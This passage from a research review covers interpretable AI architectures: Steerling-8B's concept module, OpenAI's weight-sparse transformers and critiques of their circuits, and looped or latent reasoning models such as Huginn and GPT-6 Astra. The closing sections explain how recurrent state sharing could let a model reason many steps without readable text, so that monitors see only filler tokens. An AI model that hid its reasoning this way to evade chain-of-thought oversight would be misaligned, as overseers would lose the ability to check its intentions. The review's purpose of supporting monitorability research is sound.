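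The results show no sign of a growing penalty over the range tested. But the penalty isn't quite "fixed" either, because the models with concepts improve faster as they grow, and much of that faster improvement is probably an artefact of the concept list. Every model uses the same 33,732 labelled concepts, regardless of size. In the smallest models, the concept module holds 89 percent of the weights and, by the paper's own formula, uses about two thirds of the training compute. In Steerling-8B, it holds 4 percent of the weights and uses about 3 percent of the compute. The smallest concept models therefore start with a handicap that disappears as they grow, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge steepens the curve. The fits can't show whether any penalty from the constraint itself would then stay the same, shrink or grow.

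The loss floors show how uncertain the fits are. The intervals are very wide, and the floors, taken literally, imply that models with concepts would eventually reach a loss about 0.7 nats lower than ordinary ones. It's hard to see why a module that adds constraints to the same transformer would help that much.

Madsen and colleagues plot the losses but don't state the difference in loss at equal compute, which would be the most useful number. They also gave the two kinds of model different compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations without concepts and from $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ with them. They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but together these budgets span a factor of only about 50. Steerling-8B used far more, $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, but there is no matching model without the concept module.

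The researchers used the small models to predict that Steerling-8B's loss would be 2.61 nats. The actual loss was 2.72, so the forecast was good for a model with about 250 times the largest budget in the fit. But the error of 0.11 nats is about as large as the whole gap that Skianis and colleagues measured between Backpacks and ordinary transformers, so a capability drop of that size could easily go unnoticed in the extrapolation.

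Comparing the families within each pair also doesn't show whether choosing diffusion reduces capability. Steerling's developers chose it partly for interpretability, because training on masked text makes it meaningful to remove a word from the prompt. It's unclear how much capability this choice sacrifices, since the losses of diffusion and next-token models aren't directly comparable. Changing how the researchers estimated the diffusion loss moved its floor by about 1.5 nats. Developers who only want the concept explanations can use a next-token model instead, since the concept module works on those too.

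More encouragingly, the concepts contributed more to predictions as compute increased, although larger models could have learned to make predictions without relying on them. The concept vectors also matched their labels better with more compute. Larger models were better at detecting concepts, while training on more text did more to improve the match with the labels.

### How capable Steerling-8B is

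The base model of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models averaged 57.8 percent, so Steerling-8B scored about 6 points, or 11 percent, lower. The best of them, OLMo 2, reached 67.3 percent.

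Steerling-8B beat two of the models, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 44.4 percent on GSM8K, against 13.1 for LLaMA 2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Without GSM8K, its average is 52.9, slightly below LLaMA 2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6. It scored only 14 percent on GSM8K before a final stage of training with more mathematics, so the lead probably comes from the choice of training data.

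The gap widened after Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, the instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6 percent, about 26 percent lower than the 45.4 percent average of five comparable models.

The concept module is not the only cause of this, because the other models had more compute and different data, and Steerling-8B's pretraining had problems unrelated to its concepts. The researchers gradually raised the share of masked tokens to about 80 percent, which left the model with too little context. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak before later training restored it.

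A second 8-billion-weight model, trained in the same way but without the concept module, would separate these causes. Training one would have been expensive, because pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. Outside researchers can't easily train one because Guide Labs published software for running the model but not the code for training it. The benchmarks show that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but not how much more capable it would have been without one.

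### Whether the labels are accurate

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people would agree with the names in the concept library. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that were unusually common in the passages with that label. They measured this with

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "referee" makes up 0.2 percent of the words in passages about football and 0.001 percent of all words, its lift is 200.

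Nine annotators saw only these lists, and about three of them judged each concept. They named the concept and rated how clearly the words formed one. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases, were unsure in 27 percent, and considered the words incoherent or noisy in 17 percent.

Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written each name. The library's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. The Mistral model was evidently good at naming these groups of words, though 34 concepts are only 0.1 percent of the library.

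The study tested the names against words from the labelled training text, without using Steerling-8B itself. A concept could therefore be well named "football" in the library while the corresponding variable in the model encoded something else. To check the variables, the researchers found the tokens that each concept vector promotes most strongly and had the Mistral model rate how well those tokens matched the label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, between a partial match and a good match with some noise.

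The Mistral model had also tagged the original passages and named the clusters, so it was partly rating its own work. On a small sample of passages, people rated the labels about 0.4 points higher than the model did, which suggests that its ratings weren't too high there. But neither people nor the model could tell from a list of typical words whether a concept leaks information outside its label, as the "sports" concept does with gender.

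Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects labelled concepts with an AUC of 96.2 percent. AUC is the probability that the model activates a concept more strongly on a randomly chosen passage that contains it than on one that doesn't. That score is high, but with 33,732 concepts, the model could still produce many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per concept, it would wrongly flag more than 300 concepts in an average passage.

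A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Steerling-8B* argued that training on the labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the final step, where changing a concept does change the logits. The objection is stronger for the 32 layers below, which hold almost all the weights and which nobody can read. For example, if the model rejects a loan application and the explanation is "poor cash flow", the layers below might have raised that concept's activation because of the applicant's nationality. The explanation would then be correct about the concept's effect on the word "rejected" but would leave out nationality, the reason for the decision.

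### Steering with the concepts

If the concepts work as intended, people should be able to change what the model writes by strengthening or weakening them. This is harder than editing the small table for the match report. To strengthen a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the model's state at several layers before the concept module, so the effect passes through layers that the exact split doesn't describe.

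Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that concept makes publishing words less likely, but it also promotes unrelated words that the vector had opposed, such as "breakpoints". The researchers therefore lower only the logits of tokens that the concept favours, in addition to pushing the state away from it.

They tested how well the model expressed 72 randomly chosen concepts. The Mistral model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

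| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was noticeably worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered. They attribute this to the absence of steering in training, so they added four short training phases. These used about 400 million tokens, with labels on individual words, to train the model to activate the concept and produce words that express it.

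This improved steering with almost no change on standard benchmarks, but the combined score only matched the score from asking for the concept in the prompt, and that prompting score came from the earlier, weaker model. Steering might still be useful where prompts fail, such as when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, but this experiment didn't test that.

### An outside test

*Interpretability without actionability*, a March 2026 study by researchers at the University of California San Francisco, the company Waymark and other institutions, tried to correct Steerling-8B's mistakes by changing its concepts. The model read 400 short patient cases, and the researchers checked whether it flagged those that needed urgent attention. For each case, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with the type of hazard it involved.

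In the main set of cases, written by doctors, the unedited model caught 47 hazards and missed 85. The best of the main edits fixed 17 misses but made 25 correct answers wrong. Oddly, this edit set the hazard concepts to zero instead of raising them. Setting 20 random concepts to zero fixed 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, but the difference between the two edits was not statistically significant.

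In the study, 99.92 percent of the concept activations were below 0.01. With 33,732 concepts, the other 0.08 percent is about 27 per position, close to the 32 that the design allows. A few active concepts can still have large effects on the logits, so these figures don't support the study's explanation for the failure, which is that the labelled concepts contribute almost nothing.

Random variation may explain more of the result. Nearly all activations are already close to zero, so setting 20 random concepts to zero should change very little, yet it changed 55 of the 132 answers. The model flagged 36 percent of these hazards. If it flagged cases at random at that rate, running it again would fix about 36 percent of the misses and spoil 64 percent of the correct answers. The random edit came close to these rates, fixing 31 percent and spoiling 62 percent.

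The unedited model could also barely tell hazards from harmless cases. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases. The researchers apparently used the base model, which had no training in following instructions, and scored its answers by searching for keywords. They also described the library as a set of medical concepts, although medicine makes up only 8 percent of it.

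The study therefore gives no evidence that people can use the concepts to correct errors, but it is a weak test. A fairer test would use the instruction-tuned version on a task it can mostly do, and would run the unedited model several times to measure how many answers change by chance.

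## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Steerling-8B's labelled concepts explain only the last step of each prediction. Weight-sparse transformers have no labelled concepts, but their layers have so few connections that people can sometimes trace a computation from the input tokens to the output. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in November 2025 and released their models.

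In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an alternative with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. This discourages superposition, because spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections and the model has few.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token in Python code, using the ordinary pretraining loss. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually lowered the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

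The set of nonzero weights can change during training because the program still calculates an update for every weight. A zero weight rejoins the set if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight the program would otherwise keep.

Most of the models had eight layers and a state of 2,048 numbers. One part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it, stayed dense. People can easily read such a table, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

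### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string.

A circuit is the part of the model that performs one such task, and it consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the state. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a circuit with one neuron that reads one number and writes another has three nodes and two edges.

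To find the circuit, a pruning program gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes its value at its average over the training text, so the node no longer carries information about the current input. This is called mean ablation. The program leaves the weights alone and adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes still switched on, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program favours small circuits. Gao and colleagues usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent.

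Averaged across the tasks, a sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Switching off only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the input is `print("hello` and the model must predict whether a single or a double quotation mark comes next.

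In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another classifies them, with a positive value for double quotes and a negative value for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector's output to attend to the opening quotation mark rather than the word "hello". It then copies the classifier's value to the current position, where a positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

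This explanation treats the query, the signal that starts the search, as constant. To check that, the researchers fixed the query at one value throughout the training text. The model's overall loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so the simplification is close but not exact.

This circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges connecting the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the model. Some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text, but others also respond to different things, so explaining how they produce one behaviour doesn't fully explain what they do.

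### Counting brackets, and the errors it predicts

In another task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. The researchers' simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It detects every opening bracket, then an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far:

$$\text{estimated depth} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

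A later attention head compares this average with a threshold and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough.

Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. But after 40 tokens, a nested list also has an average of 0.05, so the model will probably close it with one bracket instead of two. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the model will probably close the list with two brackets instead of one.

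Gao and colleagues found both errors. The error on long lists occurred in the circuit, in the full model, and in dense models of similar capability. These results are the paper's strongest evidence that an explanation was right, because the explanation correctly predicted how the model would behave on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

To get this neat description, however, the researchers had to remove redundant parts by hand and rescale others to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and 59 other components that the description leaves out add 1,217 more edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without already knowing the task.

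The researchers examined only three circuits this closely, spending about a day on each, and chose the ones that looked simplest. The third tracks the type of a variable in two steps. When the code defines a variable called `current` as a set, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a later head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. They were less sure of this explanation than of the one for closing strings.

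### More sparsity, more width

Setting more weights to zero while holding the total number of weights constant makes circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. A wider model has more possible places for each connection, and each neuron needs fewer connections.

Barez and colleagues see this as a possible path to models that are both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text didn't solve the problem, since it lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

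### Why it takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. If that ratio held, a sparse model would need between $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ and $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match a dense model trained with as much compute as Steerling-8B. Gao and colleagues give one range for all their models, so it's unclear whether the ratio grows with model size.

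Much of the waste comes from multiplying by zero. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. If the software does the arithmetic for every weight in a model where only 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9 percent of the weight multiplications are by zero. Skipping the zeros means using the processor's general-purpose circuits instead of its matrix units. On Nvidia's H100, that lowers the maximum speed from about 989 trillion operations per second to about 60 trillion. The H100 also has a mode for weights with two zeros in every group of four, but this can at most double the speed.

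Training is also inefficient. To decide which weights to keep, the program calculates an update for every weight and then throws nearly all of them away. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, including those at zero, and discarding most of these averages made training worse. Many neurons stop responding to any input during training, which wastes capacity.

Better software could recover some of this, and Gao and colleagues think the training problems are solvable. But they argue that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, because a chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs extra room for the wiring. They conclude that nobody will be able to train interpretable frontier models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team calls the inefficiency "terrible"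 and says they accept the downside of having to pretrain a special model because it makes the circuits so clean.

The method is therefore mainly a research tool. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models that reaches the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use them to learn what kinds of circuits to look for in frontier models.

### Bridges to existing models

A sparse model could also help people understand an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connected the two with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP component. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's state into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates it back.

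The bridges are trained to translate accurately between the sparse and dense models. Training also uses hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, with a penalty when their predictions differ from the dense model's. Without the hybrids, a bridge could translate most of the numbers well and still lose the few that matter for the prediction.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that classifies quotation marks to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model's state. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line beginning with `return` as if it began with `while`, had a weaker effect.

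These two examples show that the dense model uses information corresponding to the edited channels, but not that both models compute their answers in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training bridged models only on text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal.

### Circuits that the full model may not use

A circuit can perform a task correctly without doing it the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of whether the two match. Under a stricter standard, replacing an irrelevant node's value with its value from any other text should make no difference. Their circuits don't fully meet this standard.

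In 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Two of the tasks were to choose a pronoun, and a third was to choose between a question mark and a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The main result mostly replicated, but Drori also found several signs that the pruned circuits were unfaithful.

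Drori used the pruning program to look for a circuit that does a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where "he" or "she" belongs. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Since nothing in training would have taught the full model the nonsense rule, the program must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

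Parts of the model also changed their roles in circuits for real tasks. One attention head attended to the person's name to choose the pronoun in the full model, but gave every word equal attention in the pruned circuit. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

Pruned circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. In sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the gender opposite to the second name, but that rule fails when both people have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits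 gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences, so they had evidently learned the opposite-gender rule.

One cause may be layer normalization, which rescales the state to a standard size. Switching off most nodes shrinks the state, so rescaling it amplifies the remaining nodes. If the state shrinks to a fifth of its usual size, those nodes count five times as much, and a node with a minor role in the full model can determine the circuit's answer. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

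Drori criticizes the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training works. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. Drori's results considerably weaken the evidence for the sixteenfold difference in circuit size, because that difference depends on the pruning program. They weaken the evidence for the bracket-counting circuit less, because the error predicted from that circuit appeared in the full model.

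### What counts as a smaller circuit

The sixteenfold figure counts edges, and a sparse model has fewer edges everywhere. Zhang (2026) showed in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that such counts can be misleading. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from trained image classifiers, then compared circuits that matched their own models equally well. The circuits in the sparser models had about a third and a ninth as many weights, but slightly more nodes. Circuits in the original model contained 15 percent of all nodes, and those in the sparser models contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more.

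Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks, so counting edges probably doesn't explain the whole difference in language models. Zhang also removed weights after training and kept at least a tenth of them, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their models to work with as few as a thousandth. Still, Zhang's experiment is a good reason not to assume that deleting weights from an existing model will make it easier to understand.

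Comparing circuits across models is just as delicate. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares a dense model with one that has 75 percent of its weights at zero, both of which predict steps in short logical proofs. The apparent match between their circuits came mostly from how the software broke ties. The overlap between the models' ten highest-scoring attention heads was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke ties in the same order. With ties broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, about what chance would produce (0.155).

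This complicates the plan to study sparse models and then look for the same circuits in dense ones. The two models might still carry out similar steps with different components, and Sheng and Fu give one example where they seem to. Their circuits also identified components that matter specifically for multi-rule proofs. When they removed the components that the sparse model's circuits used only for those proofs, accuracy on them fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the corresponding single-rule proofs stayed above 99 percent.

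Even within one sparse model, a circuit that explains how the model handles one phrasing of a task might not explain how it handles another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested models that OpenAI had released, including one with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. The sparse models used different circuits for different templates of the same task, with little overlap.

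### Reading one weight at a time

If sparse training makes a model easier to interpret, people should be able to explain its individual weights without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on a sample of nonzero MLP weights from four models.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. Another language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". The researchers scored each rule $f$ by

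$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

Here $\text{CE}_0$ is the model's normal loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ is its loss with the weight removed, and $\text{CE}_f$ is its loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats, and restoring it only after `import` and `from` reduces that increase to 0.0001 nats, the recovery is 0.9.

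A rule that applied almost everywhere would also score well, so a rule could apply to at most half the text. A weight passed if restoring it only where its best rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the loss, and restoring it only where that rule did not apply recovered at most 25 percent. For the strictest measure, the score had to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
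|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. This result doesn't depend on the pruning program, so it supports sparse training even if many of the published circuits are unfaithful.

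But at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have had a meaning that the rules couldn't express, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to ideas such as "this phrase names a person". The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the four models always ranked in the same order.

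### Cheaper ways to get simple connections

Because training a sparse model from scratch is expensive, several groups have tried to get similar benefits from existing models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains a pretrained transformer to make its attention sparse while preserving its pretraining loss. It leaves the MLP layers unchanged.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite each dense weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse ones:

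$$W \approx AB$$

Each new intermediate unit reads only a few numbers of the state through the matrix $A$ and writes to only a few through the matrix $B$. The units can then serve as the nodes of a circuit.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. With the combined errors, the model's loss was 3.90 nats, and further training of the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The rewritten model needed 20.6 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the 2.9 billion used for the model trained from scratch. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of comparable size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly reduced its performance, so the model didn't depend on that circuit.

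The saving is large, but about 32 percent of the transformer's weights were nonzero in this comparison, compared with 0.1 percent in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

Developers can also limit the number of active neurons and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. They had a language model describe a sample of the neurons, then use each description to guess which passages would activate that neuron. The guesses were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for chance. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the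 dense one, a far smaller penalty than OpenAI's. But its connections are still dense, so knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't make it easy to trace how one neuron affects another.

Gao and colleagues had hopes for a third approach, mixture-of-experts models. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each of the 768 experts in a layer writes to its own single number in the layer's output, so no two experts can overwrite each other. On a measure of how specifically a description fits each of these numbers, the model scored 0.523, compared with 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

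At about equal compute per token, the readable model had a loss of 2.417 nats, slightly better than the dense model's 2.452. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model did better than both, reaching 2.22 with only 3 percent more compute. A developer who chose the readable model over ordinary experts would give up about 0.2 nats, which means roughly 18 percent less probability on the correct token.

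## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

Weight-sparse transformers and concept modules make some of a network's internal numbers easier to understand. Current language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering a hard question, without any special design. Researchers call this a chain of thought. Its steps don't come with probabilities, as the Scientist AI's intermediate statements do, but people can read them. Developers could lose that by choosing a design that does its long reasoning in internal states.

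### Why long reasoning passes through text

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. Attention in layer 10 can read what earlier positions had computed by the end of layer 9, but not what they computed in later layers. Information from the last layer can get back to the first only through the token that the program picks and appends to the text. A model with 28 layers, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, can therefore do at most 28 layers of computation in sequence before it has to output a token.

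Suppose a model is given a list of 200 people, along with the person each one always passes a parcel to, and must work out who holds the parcel after 100 passes. If each layer can look up one pass, a model with 28 layers can follow 28 passes before it must write a name. Following all 100 passes takes four runs through the layers, so the model writes at least three intermediate names before the answer.

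The limit is looser than this suggests, because some problems have shortcuts. The model could work out, for all 200 people at once, where two passes lead, then four, then eight, and reach 100 in about seven rounds. Adding a thousand numbers in pairs takes ten rounds. The network's depth forces a model to write out its steps only when each step must wait for the result of the one before.

The route through text is also narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. An internal state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds up to

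$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

so a model would have to write about 3,900 tokens to pass on as much as one state can hold. Both figures are ceilings. Written text is partly predictable, and at a loss of 2 nats a token carries only about 2.9 bits on average. The entries of a state are also partly redundant, and nobody knows how many of the 65,536 bits a model could put to use.

### Designs that reason in hidden states

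The most direct way around the bottleneck is continuous thought. The program feeds the model's final state back in as the next input instead of picking a token, and the model produces words only for the answer. Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, using the small model GPT-2. It scored 97.0 percent on a logic test that requires searching through many possible paths, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning, but 34.1 percent on school mathematics, compared with 42.9 percent. On both tests, it used about a third as many generation steps as written reasoning.

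Recurrent depth keeps the tokens but does more work before each one, by running the same layers several times. Engineers also call these models looped transformers. In Huginn, an experimental model with 3.5 billion weights, the computation is

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

where $P$ is a pair of layers that prepares the input $x$, $R$ is a block of four layers that revises the state $s$ again and again, and $C$ is a final pair of layers that turns the result into token probabilities $p$. The state starts as random noise. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers do the work of $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$.

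| Design | Layers in sequence before the next readable token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 28 layers | 28 |
| Huginn with 32 loops | 132 |
| Continuous thought with 28 layers, run 100 times before it writes | 2,800 |

Looping addresses a weakness in ordinary transformers. They often can't combine two facts they have learned without writing out the intermediate step, as described in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). A model might have learned who composed an opera and where that composer was born, yet fail to answer directly when asked where the opera's composer was born. In published experiments, a model that loops a few layers many times has often matched a model of the same total depth with separate layers on reasoning tasks.

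It's less clear that the loops contain anything like a chain of thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for the intermediate results of arithmetic problems in Huginn's states and found only limited evidence of them. Extra loops also helped much less than letting a model write out its steps. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) reports that looped models in practice still fall short in linking their internal states to the text they produce, though it describes the design as promising.

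*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that existing methods that replace written steps with internal states do worse than written reasoning in models above a billion weights, and that the gap widens as models grow. The paper tests looping as a possible remedy. Its findings suggest that the extra bits in a hidden state have so far been hard to use. A likely reason is that models can train on an enormous supply of human examples of written reasoning, but no one can write down the correct internal state for the third step of a proof.

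Some newer designs are reportedly much cheaper to run on particular tasks. In August 2026, the company Pathway described BDH-CQ, a model that solves the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark without reasoning in words. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. However, puzzles about rotating shapes are well suited to reasoning without words, and the two systems differ in much more than whether they reason in words.

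### Looping in a frontier model

Hidden-state reasoning moved from research into a released model in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that part of the model uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique's use to keep the reasoning legible. Several of Kahn's sources worried less about Astra itself than that other companies could copy the technique and take it further.

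The amount of looping matters more than whether a model loops at all. Raschka (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that loops don't suppress a chain of thought by themselves, because they only add computation before each token, as more layers would. A looped model may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger ordinary model.

Researchers therefore want to measure depth directly. A 2026 paper from Google DeepMind defined "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest sequence of computation a model can do without passing through something readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a specific measure that companies could publish for their architectures. The only figure in circulation for Astra comes from CFi.CN's *GPT-6 Astra启用Loop Transformer 算力与AI安全迎新催* (2026), a Chinese financial news item that says,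 without naming a source, that Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra is a modest step. In the parcel puzzle, doubling the depth from 28 to 56 cuts the number of names the model has to write from three to one.

The bound can fail, however, because of how a looped model stores its states. Models store the states that attention will read later so they don't have to recompute them. A looped model produces a set of these for every loop, which takes a lot of memory, so engineers may keep only some of them and share them between loops. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that the first loop at a new token could then read what the last loop had computed at an earlier token. Information would pass from later loops to earlier ones without going through text. A model with an effective depth of 100 that wrote 50 meaningless filler tokens could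 in principle do 5,000 layers of work in sequence, and a reader would see only the filler. Anyone relying on a depth limit has to know how the model stores its states as well as how often it loops.

People might try to read the loops instead. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, who had worked with Huginn, suggests that each loop's state could be converted into a likely next token, since the model might have stopped looping there. But single tokens are much less informative than a paragraph of reasoning.

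Probes on looped models, like probes on ordinary models, can succeed by detecting information that was already in the input. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input leaked information about the reward, then trained a probe at every loop. Every probe detected its target perfectly, but so did a probe on the model before reinforcement learning and another on the raw input. The perfect scores therefore gave no evidence about what happened in the loops.

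### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and a large group of colleagues from companies, universities and non-profits argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning is a rare opportunity for safety. They observed that a human or automated monitor can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Bengio was a co-author, as was Pachocki, whose company later released Astra.

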